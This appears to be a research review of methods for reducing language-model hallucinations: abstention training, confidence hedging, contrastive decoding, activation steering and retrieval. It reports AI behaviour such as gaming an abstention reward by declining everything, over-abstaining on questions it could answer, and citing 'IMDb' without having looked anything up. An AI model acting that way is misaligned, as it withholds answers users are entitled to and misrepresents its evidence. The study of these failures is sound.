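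"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a perfect answer. A guess gets p on average, so the best policy on this reward alone is to decline every question. To counter this, the training objective also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The original Qwen 3 8B rarely declined, even when invited to, so always declining would incur a large penalty. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

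On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The drop appears to be 44.4 percentage points on PopQA and 21.7 on GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam. (The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages, but they average to the overall 33-point drop.) In long answers, the share of false claims fell by 39.3% and the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, so the claims the model dropped were mostly false.

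A reward proportional to the share of correct claims also reduced false claims, though by less, and it lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 22.8%. Binary RAR lowered it by 1.4%. Chen and colleagues think that partial credit lets a model raise its reward by changing its style. But binary RAR doesn't penalize a false claim that none of the retrieved pages mentions.

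Earlier researchers reduced hallucinations by shifting a model's activations while it ran, but this requires monitoring every conversation. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues train the effect of that shift into the weights. They change only part of one layer and report 30–40% fewer hallucinations on several sets of short questions. CASAL needed about a thirtieth of the computation and a twentieth of the data that common fine-tuning methods use. It also worked on subjects outside its training data.

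Such a small change makes it less likely that the training disturbed many stored facts. The 30–40% figure is harder to interpret, because withholding 30% of answers at random would also cut wrong answers by about 30%. Yang and colleagues' claim that the model still answers the questions it knows therefore matters more than the size of the reduction.

### The cost of declining too often

Every method withholds some answers that were right. About 16% of the answers that TruthRL withheld were right before training. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many answers it withholds and how accurate the model was.

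After TruthRL training, Qwen 3 answered only 20% of the questions on PopQA. Of the answers it withheld, 89% had been wrong, but withholding answers at random would have given about 78%, the share of all its answers that had been wrong. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that the model withheld roughly four in ten of the answers it had previously got right, and that 31% of the answers it still gave were wrong. Llama 3.1 withheld answers far more accurately than chance on TriviaQA. Of its withheld answers, 71% had been wrong, which is lower than Qwen 3's 89%, but only 19% of all its answers had been wrong. It withheld less than 4% of its right answers.

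A cautious model therefore withholds few correct answers on subjects it knows well but many on obscure ones, where people have the most reason to ask. Chen and colleagues note that earlier training methods often made models decline too much, regardless of how hard the question was. Whichever design the developer uses, the imperfect confidence signal limits how well the model can choose when to decline.

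How much over-abstention matters also depends on how much harm an error can do. Someone who hears "I don't know" about a band's first gig loses a few seconds looking it up. A wrong drug dose can do harm that no number of extra right answers makes up for. A threshold lets a developer treat the two cases differently with one model, which abstention training so far does not allow.

### How to read AA-Omniscience scores

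The best-known public measure of these trade-offs is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't fully right, including partly right answers and refusals.

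Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. On the same replies, its risk is about 13% but its hallucination rate is about 57%, because the hallucination rate divides the 12% it got wrong by the 21% it didn't get right.

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it fails to give the right one. It is a poor guide to how many false statements a user will see. A model that gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 67%, although it makes no more errors. Withholding answers at random improves the rate, which falls from 100% to 48% in the example of 1,000 questions.

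Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both at 4%, followed by a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Argon's low rate is an achievement for a leading model, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's rise in the company's overall ranking to fewer hallucinations. But versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Argon can't be getting more than about two-thirds of the questions right. Argon gives wrong answers to fewer than 4% of the questions and Fable to about 12%, but Fable also gives at least a fifth more right answers. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check the answer.

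Models have improved a great deal on this test since it launched in November 2025, when only three scored above zero, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but scored higher, at about −6, because it declined much more often and so had a hallucination rate of only 26%.

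Much of the progress since then has come from models knowing or recalling more. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its 7-point margin mainly to higher accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%, but that its hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, which cancelled out, so neither change was visible in the net score. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5.

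### What the model would still say

Even when abstention lowers the risk, the model can usually still produce the false answer. In a threshold system, the model writes that answer in full every time, and the system discards it.

A model trained to abstain can still give the same answers as before. When Chen and colleagues asked their models for a best guess on questions they could otherwise decline, accuracy was about the same as before training, and so was the rate of wrong answers. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, could raise or suppress abstention by changing a model's internal activity while it ran. An "I don't know" may therefore hide a false answer that the model would give if someone suppressed the abstention.

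Declining to answer does not remove a false fact from the weights, so the model may still state it when a later prompt asks for a best guess. This matters less when the model never stored the fact and would only be guessing, because there is no false fact to remove and declining is the right response.

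## Saying how sure the model is

A model that can only answer or decline must either state a 60% guess as fact or withhold it. Yona and colleagues propose that the model instead give the guess and say how doubtful it is. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations, and would require the doubt a model expresses to match its internal uncertainty, a property they call *faithful uncertainty*. Readers would then get the right answers that a cautious model withholds, along with some wrong ones, all marked as guesses.

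### Comparing words with confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, had already worked out a way to measure this match. They score every claim in a reply on two scales from 0 to 1. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give to the claim after seeing only the reply. *Confidence* is how reliably the model repeats the claim. To estimate it, the researchers ask the same question 20 more times, find the share of new answers that contradict the claim, and subtract that share from 1. Another language model does the judging in both cases. The score for a reply is:

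faithfulness = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and confidence

Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question with "The Stone Roses". Of 20 further answers, 12 also name The Stone Roses and 8 name Oasis, so its confidence is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. With made-up values for how decisive each wording sounds, the scores are:

| Reply | Decisiveness | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was The Stone Roses." | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
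| "It was probably The Stone Roses." | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "There's a slim chance it was The Stone Roses." | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three replies name the wrong band, but the score takes no account of that.

To compare models, the researchers sort answers into ten bands by confidence, average the scores within each band, and then average the bands. A model that states everything flatly scores about 0.5, which they treat as the baseline for hedging unrelated to confidence. That baseline is too low. If a model attached the same hedge to every answer, and readers took it to mean 50%, the average gap between the hedge and the model's confidence would be 0.25 and the model would score 0.75. A score below 0.75 therefore doesn't prove that a model's hedges follow its confidence.

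The measure also depends on how well the judging model interprets hedges. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2024 judging method's scores with people's ratings of the same hedges and found a correlation of only 0.21. A different judge with new instructions reached 0.67.

### Repeating an answer and being right

A developer can check whether a model's words match its confidence without knowing the true answer. The developer can sample the model to work out how much it should hedge, then train it to hedge that much. Yona and colleagues argue that matching words to confidence is therefore solvable in principle, even if models never learn to separate truths from errors reliably. They add that a model that can detect its own uncertainty could use it to decide when to look something up.

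But a faithful "I'm confident" means only that the model would probably give the same answer again. If a model had learnt from a faulty web page that The Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, all 20 further answers might agree. Stating the claim without a hedge would then get a perfect score for faithfulness, even though the claim is false. Yona and colleagues still count such mistakes as hallucinations. Hedging the answers the model repeats less consistently helps only to the extent that the answers it does repeat are more often right, so the limits on discrimination apply here too.

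Outdated facts are a likely source of honest mistakes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Adding "possibly" would not correct the second error, because the reader needs to know which part of the UK the rule covers. Yona and colleagues accept that a single confidence number isn't enough for such cases. A model may be unsure because it lacks a fact or because the question is ambiguous, and each kind of uncertainty needs different wording.

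### Whether a hedged error is still an error

A developer could eliminate confident errors by putting "possibly" in front of every answer, but the model would then score worse on faithful uncertainty, because it would hedge even the answers it gives every time it is asked. The charge of redefinition therefore applies to the count of confident errors reported alone, but not to the whole proposal. A developer who also reports the total number of wrong answers can't hide any by changing the definition.

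Still, philosophers who study assertion give some reason to doubt the new definition's suggestion that a hedged error is less of an error. If someone asks who played at the Boardwalk and hears "Probably The Stone Roses", it makes sense to reply "That's false, it was Oasis." Benton and van Elswyk (2020) use a similar exchange in *Hedged Assertion* to show that a hedge can weaken the speaker's commitment without changing the claim. On this account, the hedged answer is just as wrong as an unhedged one, but the speaker is less at fault for giving it.

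How much a speaker is at fault depends on what they owe the listener. The best-known answer, most closely associated with Timothy Williamson (1996), is that a speaker must assert only what they know. Benton and van Elswyk find support for this in ordinary speech. "Oasis played there, but I don't know that they did" sounds contradictory, while "Oasis played there, I believe, but I don't know that they did" sounds fine. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that a plain statement signals knowledge by default, and a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one. According to van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, the hedge also reduces the speaker's responsibility and changes what the listener is entitled to believe.

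This suggests a rule that speakers who hedge a claim must be in the position their hedge describes. Faithful uncertainty applies that rule to degrees of confidence, but some hedges describe evidence instead. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 2 13B, an open model, to name a film's director and hedge if uncertain. It gave a name "according to IMDb", although it had not looked anything up. That hedge would be misleading even if it conveyed the right amount of doubt.

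For plain statements, faithful uncertainty demands less than the knowledge norm does. Nobody can know something false, so a confident false statement breaks the norm, even when the speaker has excellent evidence, as *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) points out. Rival norms divide the cases differently:

- *Must we know what we say?* (2005) argues that assertions need only be true, and that general rules of conversation explain the rest. This also condemns the honest mistake, but a lucky guess stated flatly would meet the norm.
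- Other philosophers require only belief, or reasonable belief, which could excuse the honest mistake. Faithful uncertainty is closest to these views.
- Some let the standard vary with context, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes, so that justified belief is enough in some conversations and knowledge is necessary in others.

A few philosophers go further and allow people to assert things they consider less likely than not. On that view, someone guessing in a pub quiz doesn't need to hedge. The context-dependent view seems the most useful for a developer because, as with declining to answer, the harm an error can do varies with the subject. All these theories concern people, who can be held responsible for what they say, so they help more with predicting how readers will interpret a model's statements than with judging whether the model is at fault.

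### Prompting and training models to hedge

Models rarely hedge unless told to. Yona and colleagues (2024) tested five models from OpenAI and Google, and none hedged under a standard prompt, even on questions where their answers varied a lot. Instructions to express doubt raised the best scores on PopQA to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. But the hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence, so the improvement probably came largely from hedging more.

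*MetaFaith* uses more elaborate instructions, written by a second language model. They describe the model being prompted as keenly aware of its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple instruction and 0.75 with these prompts. It scored 0.68–0.69 when the prompts included the hedging phrases but not the description. All four models tested this way kept more than half of their improvement without the description. None of the four scored above 0.75, the score a model would get by hedging every answer to the same moderate degree.

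Eikema and colleagues changed the weights instead. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and added a hedge to each answer, based on how many of the other samples agreed with it. An answer with 60% agreement was given the hedge "likely", for example. They then fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers. This training never used the correct answers, so it should have taught the model new wording but no new facts.

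When three models put the hedges within the sentence, their scores on PopQA rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79. The hedges followed the models' confidence. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.78, but would have scored roughly 0.63 if it had used the same mix of hedges at random. The range of answers it gave stayed close to the original, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on three sets of questions. This is good evidence that developers can train a model to hedge without changing most of its answers.

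The hedged answers were not always useful, though. About a third of OLMo's hedges on PopQA described its own answer as "impossible", the label for agreement of 10% or less. Ruling out one person is little help to someone who asks who directed a film. The accuracy test only checked whether the reply contained the right name, so it would have counted "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" as correct if Allen was the director.

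The highest scores come from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a confidence score after each sentence. They rewarded correct answers and confidence scores that matched the agreement between samples. Each model also predicted how well its confidence scores would match, and training gave extra weight to good replies for which this prediction was accurate. A second model then turned the numbers into hedges.

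They compared their method with the earlier ones, using a revised version of the faithfulness measure. The figures are averages over ten sets of questions, and those for reinforcement learning are for the numerical scores:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen 3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
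| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra weight | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Full method | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

After the second model turned the numbers into words, the full method scored 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 0.61 and 0.70 with MetaFaith prompts. The full method was also about equally faithful at high and low confidence, which uniform hedging could not achieve.

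The accuracy results fit the expression-only view less well. Llama's accuracy rose by 10 points, probably because the training also rewarded right answers. Fine-tuning on hedged answers cut Qwen's accuracy by 17 points here, though it had preserved accuracy well in the original experiments. Training on short trivia answers may have hurt Qwen on other tasks, such as maths, without erasing any facts. Even if no facts were lost, a developer can't assume that training a model to hedge leaves everything else unchanged.

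Developers can also add hedges to a finished reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this, but its hedges are only as good as the confidence signal they are based on. The most robust signal it tested requires several samples for each question.

### Outdated labels and imitation

Fine-tuning on hedged answers relies on labels that describe the model as it was before training. Suppose a model names Oasis in half of its sampled answers, so the training text says "possibly Oasis". If later training helps the model recall Oasis every time, that label trains it to express doubt it no longer has. The model may also forget a fact that is still labelled "certainly". Yona and colleagues call this the "bootstrapping paradox". It was probably a small problem for Eikema and colleagues, because their models' answers hardly changed, but it matters more for a commercial model that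 goes through many rounds of training.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem. Liu and colleagues estimate the model's current confidence from the replies it writes during training. The target therefore changes with the model until this training stops, but later fine-tuning could make the hedges outdated again.

Even with up-to-date labels, a model may learn to express doubt without using any internal signal of it. Questions about rare names usually go with low confidence, so a model could score well on PopQA by learning to write "possibly" whenever it sees an unfamiliar name. Something like this may have happened with the version of Qwen without the extra weight. It scored 0.75 on PopQA, the source of its training questions, but only 0.20 on HaluEval. The full method scored at least 0.82 on all ten sets, which makes such a narrow shortcut unlikely. A broader one, such as hedging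 on any question that looks hard, could still work across sets.

Researchers could test whether a model's hedges reflect its internal confidence by altering that confidence while keeping the question the same. If the hedge doesn't change, the model is probably responding to the question alone. They could also ask a second model to predict the first one's confidence. If its predictions are as accurate as the first model's hedges, those hedges give no evidence that the first model has special access to its own state. Yona and colleagues point to work on both kinds of test, and consider the question a basic unsolved problem for anyone training models to hedge.

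### How readers respond to hedges

The value of a faithful hedge depends on what readers do with it. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and hedges 20 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Readers who look up every hedged answer catch 30 errors. Readers who dismiss hedged answers avoid the same 30 errors but lose 20 right answers, just as if the model had declined to answer them. Readers who ignore the hedges believe all 40 errors.

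Some evidence suggests that people do pay attention to hedges. The 2024 paper on faithful uncertainty cites a user study by a different Kim and colleagues (2024), which suggests that hedges in ordinary language can reduce over-reliance on models when people are looking for information. *MetaFaith* cites earlier research in which expressions of uncertainty made people more cautious and more accurate when working with AI. But cautious readers may also stop trusting answers that are right, so a study has to measure separately how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

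In tests of the newer hedging methods, people chose which replies they preferred. Raters chose MetaFaith's replies 83% of the time over those from a model simply told to hedge. Replies from Liu and colleagues' 2026 method won 95–98% of comparisons with those from a model fine-tuned on hedged answers, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Both tests compared one kind of hedging with another, so they don't show whether people prefer hedged answers to plain ones, or whether hedges stop people from believing false answers.

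Users may well dislike constant hedging, and Yona and colleagues consider the objection that developers train models to sound decisive partly for this reason. They reply that they want models to hedge factual claims, not creative writing, and that in a long answer a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain. This seems reasonable, but they offer no data on how users react.

Readers also need to know what a hedge means. Regular users might learn to interpret an assistant's "probably" if it always stood for the same confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence across the sentences where it used that phrase. On new questions from the same set, this average differed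 from the model's actual confidence by 0.08–0.16, depending on the model. On other sets, the difference was 0.12–0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The ranking of phrases from least to most confident looked more stable partly because it included unhedged sentences. When the researchers left those out, the correlation between rankings on different sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen 3 32B. A user who has learnt how far to trust a model's "probably" on history questions could therefore misjudge it on medical ones.

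## Changing answers while the model runs

A hedged answer can still be wrong. Developers can also try to get the right answer from a model without changing its parameters, by adjusting its predictions, shifting its internal activations or putting documents in the prompt. Of these, only documents can reliably supply a fact that the model never learnt.

### Subtracting one prediction from another

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output determines the next word. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) also looked at what earlier layers would have predicted. They found that in LLaMA 7B, an early open model, predictions of words like "was" stopped changing in the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates kept changing until the last few. If the later layers add the facts, a word whose probability rises between the early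 and late layers is more likely to be right.

DoLa therefore does the following for each new word:

1. It works out next-word probabilities from the last layer and from several earlier ones.
2. It picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's.
3. It discards every word whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top word's.
4. It scores each remaining word as log(final probability ÷ early probability), and turns the scores back into probabilities.

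Chuang and colleagues use the example of Olympia, the capital of Washington State, competing with the better-known Seattle. Made-up probabilities show the effect:

| Next word | Early layer | Final layer | Final ÷ early | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Tacoma | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | Discarded |

Without the third step, Tacoma would win, because its tiny probability grew tenfold.

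On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points in four LLaMA models. The reason differed between models. In LLaMA 7B, truthful answers rose from 30% to 42%. In LLaMA 33B, truthful answers fell from 63% to 56%, but the combined score rose because the model wrote "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative, only 8% of the time, down from 38%. Subtracting the predictions of the smaller LLaMA 7B from those of LLaMA 33B instead raised truthful answers to 82% and "I have no comment" replies to 63%.

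Later methods changed what the model is compared with. *PruneCD* (2025) uses a copy of the model with some layers removed. Others use a copy that developers have deliberately trained to give false answers, and score each word as:

score = β × log(original model's probability) − log(false model's probability)

Here β sets how much weight the original model gets. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Learning from Hallucinations*, compared this method with others on Llama 2 7B Chat. With this method, the model ranked the best answer first on 46% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 37%, but it needed 2.2 times the memory and took 1.9 times as long per token. DoLa lowered the share to 33%. A lighter version of Kadotani and colleagues' method, which adds small components to a single model, reached 40%. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the gains shrank to about 4 points for the full method and 2 for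 the lighter one.

*Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds a second copy of the model, trained on factual answers, and raises the probability of the words that copy favours. The score on the same test, TruthfulQA, rose from 38% to 51%. When the model had to judge whether a reply contained a hallucination, accuracy rose less, from 45% to 50% on conversations and from 44% to 47% on general requests. About half the replies did contain one, so the improved model still did no better than random guessing. The factual copy could also contribute facts it learnt in its own training, so even the TruthfulQA gain doesn't show that the original model had stored those facts.

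### Tests on newer models

DoLa's original gains came from models that hadn't been trained as assistants. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tried it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already gave truthful and informative answers to 61% of TruthfulQA questions. None of seven DoLa settings improved on that in a test of 200 questions. Adding a little randomness to the choice of words, which takes no extra computation, raised the score by 2 points on a smaller set.

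Sun also varied the strength of the contrast. As it increased, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while the share of truthful ones stayed between 84% and 93% with no clear trend. Sun concludes that the method "induces caution rather than improved factual accuracy", which is a form of masking in which the model answers less.

Sun tested most strengths on only 50 questions and used reimplementations of the earlier methods. The scores also depend on which model marks the answers. The same unmodified answers scored 61% when Llama 3.3 70B marked them and 39% when GPT-6 Astra did. When the tested model criticised and rewrote its own answers, its score rose by 3 points with Llama as the marker and fell by 4 with Astra.

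Results were also uneven in other tests. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa helped several older models on TruthfulQA, but that contrastive methods made Gemma 2 2B worse at FACTOR, a test in which the model must choose the true continuation of a passage. *Steering off Course* (2025) calls DoLa and two other methods "extremely brittle across models and tasks".

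TruthfulQA may explain some of the disagreement. Sun gained 19 points on the full test with a prompt that told the model to check common beliefs. So a method can score well by making a model less likely to accept popular answers, which would not help it recall where an obscure band first played. Ordinary step-by-step thinking also gained 6 points on TriviaQA, where a general tendency to reject popular answers is less useful.

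### Pushing activations towards the truth

Activation steering acts earlier, before the model computes word probabilities. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran TruthfulQA questions through LLaMA 7B with right and wrong answers attached. They recorded the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and trained a probe on it. The best probe separated right answers from wrong ones with 83% accuracy.

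They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each head, they subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, which gives a direction, θ. Whenever the model writes a new token, the method shifts each chosen head along its direction:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength of the push.

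Steering doubled the combined TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Evasive answers explain little of that gain, because the scores imply that about 98% of the steered answers were still informative. In Vicuna, a similar model, the combined score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but the implied share of informative answers fell from 93% to 84%. Stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment".

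The direction is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. If steering turns a wrong name into the right one, the model must already have stored enough information to produce it. But steering can also make a model generally more sceptical, which also raises TruthfulQA scores. Tests on other questions help to separate these effects. With the directions learnt from TruthfulQA, LLaMA 7B gained 4.7 points on Natural Questions and 1.5 on TriviaQA. Both tests were multiple-choice, so the model could not gain by declining to answer. Steering therefore probably brings out some stored facts, though far fewer than the Alpaca result suggests.

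Li and colleagues also point out that a developer can write the shift into the model's bias parameters, which are constants that the network adds at each layer. This gives the same outputs as applying the shift while the model runs, but it changes parameters. CASAL similarly trains the effect of steering into the weights.

Newer evaluations disagree about how well steering works and what it costs:

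- *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports higher TruthfulQA scores for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with little loss of general ability. The researchers had only 81 questions, which they split between finding the direction and testing it.
- In Sun's tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the best setting of Inference-Time Intervention scored 2 points below no intervention.
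- Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering towards various behaviours worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual examples.
- In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one way of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty cost it 16 points on MMLU, because it also pushed neutral text that needed no correction. Another method stayed within about 3 points of the original score.

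The side effects can also extend to behaviour unrelated to facts. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found few side effects in most cases where steering reduced hallucinations. But in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering against one type of hallucination caused large changes in implicit bias and political views. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) attributes such problems to overlapping internal representations, which cause a change meant for one behaviour to affect others.

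A lower hallucination rate can also mislead if answers get shorter. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that stronger steering lowered the hallucination rate of models that process images, but made their answers progressively shorter. The method seemed to work by ending answers early rather than correcting them. Tests of steering on text should therefore count how many correct claims remain, as well as how many false ones disappear.

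### Putting the fact in the prompt

In retrieval, the system turns a question into a search, selects relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. This counts as an output-side fix because it doesn't change the model's stored facts. But it goes beyond the expression-only view, which aims to convey existing knowledge better, because the answer can contain a fact that the model never stored.

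For short questions, the gains are much larger than those from contrast or steering. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with thinking and web search got 95% of SimpleQA right. A model can hardly score much higher, because about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong.

*HalluHard* is a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model being tested has to cite sources for its claims. An automated judge opens the sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each one exists and supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails, so a true statement with a bad citation counts too. For programming, the judge instead looks for invented packages and functions, and fails the whole response if it finds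 any.

Fan and colleagues tested two models, both since overtaken, with and without search. The figures are hallucination rates:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 with thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
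| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research and medicine. It did not clearly help Claude in programming or GPT-5.2 in law, where the rates rose slightly.

The rates without search exaggerate how much the models got wrong, because a model citing from memory can state a true fact and attach the wrong paper. But search did more than repair citations. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7%, and the share that the source did not support from 84% to 30%. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28% to 6%, but unsupported claims fell only from 74% to 52%, because GPT-5.2 often found a real paper and attributed to it something it did not contain.

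Fan and colleagues suggest that access to the text explains part of this. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedic pages. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a fall as large as Claude's.

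### Whether search hides a model's ignorance

Yona and colleagues argue that search hides the reliability problem. Most tests score only the final answer, so a low error rate may reflect a good search engine rather than the model's ability to recognize its own limits. The weakness appears when the search fails or returns something unexpected. In their terms, tools solve the storage problem, because the model no longer has to hold every fact, but create a control problem, because it has to decide when to search, when it has found enough, and whether to rely on a page that contradicts its memory. They cite evidence that current search agents search far more than they need to.

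One reply is that someone asking about a drug dose needs the right dose, and doesn't care whether the model could have predicted its own mistake. This reply is stronger when search rarely fails. Suppose search settles 95 of 100 questions, and the model answers the other 5 from memory and gets 2 wrong. Predicting its mistakes perfectly could then prevent only 2 errors. If search settles 60 questions, and the model gets half of the other 40 wrong, it could prevent 20.

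A model that uses self-awareness to search only when it is unsure will never look up a false or outdated fact that it is confident about. A system that searches on every factual question can catch these errors, but it also makes many unnecessary searches. To correct an error, it must still use the page's answer instead of the one in the model's memory. Yona and colleagues want a model to weigh the page against its memory, which protects it from a bad page but could also make it reject a good one that corrects an outdated fact.

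A model that decides for itself when to search could skip the search on obscure subjects, where its memory is least reliable. In a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer about invented artworks and papers but tended to guess about obscure real ones. They suggest that an obscure real name appears in the training text just enough to encourage a guess.

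*HalluHard* also shows an error that knowing when to search would not prevent. When GPT-5.2 made an unsupported claim about a paper, the paper it had found was often suitable, so the model needed to check its claim against the text. For most users, search is still the best of these fixes, because it replaces more wrong answers with right ones than contrast or steering does. A developer who relies on it should test the system with search off and with a wrong page among the results, since neither behavior can be predicted from a high score under normal conditions.

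## Fine-tuning and its effect on stored facts

Search and steering don't change a model's weights, but developers have already changed the weights of any commercial assistant in post-training. Much of the case for the expression-only view depends on what happens when that training includes facts the model hadn't already learned.

### Training a model to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports two of his examples. Suppose a fine-tuning set includes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that picked this up in pre-training learns nothing new about films, but it learns to answer such questions from what it has stored. Now suppose the set also asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and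 the model has never come across the answer, "Solo". The answer is true, but training rewards the model for producing a title it has no basis for.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two possible results of fine-tuning a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise that question and answer, which does no harm but little good, because users will ask about other things. Or it may generalise and learn to make up answers when it doesn't know them.

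The people who write the training answers can't easily avoid this, because they can't see what the model has stored, and one model may have to guess an answer that another knows. Schulman therefore expected the Alpaca recipe, which trains a small model on ChatGPT's answers, to teach the small model to answer as if it had stored everything ChatGPT had. Goldberg adds that the small model might also copy ChatGPT's "I don't know" on questions it could have answered.

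Both recommend reinforcement learning, in which made-up answers tend to score badly. Goldberg points out that if a model never writes "I don't know", this training has no such answers to reward, so developers may have to start with some written examples of declining to answer.

Readers objected in the comments under Goldberg's post. One argued that if fine-tuning updates all the weights, the model can store "Solo" as it would in pre-training, and that nobody claims pre-training teaches models to lie. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models fine-tuned on written answers hallucinated less than both the base models and the models trained further with reinforcement learning. In 2023, neither side had a controlled experiment to cite.

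### The claim that alignment teaches format

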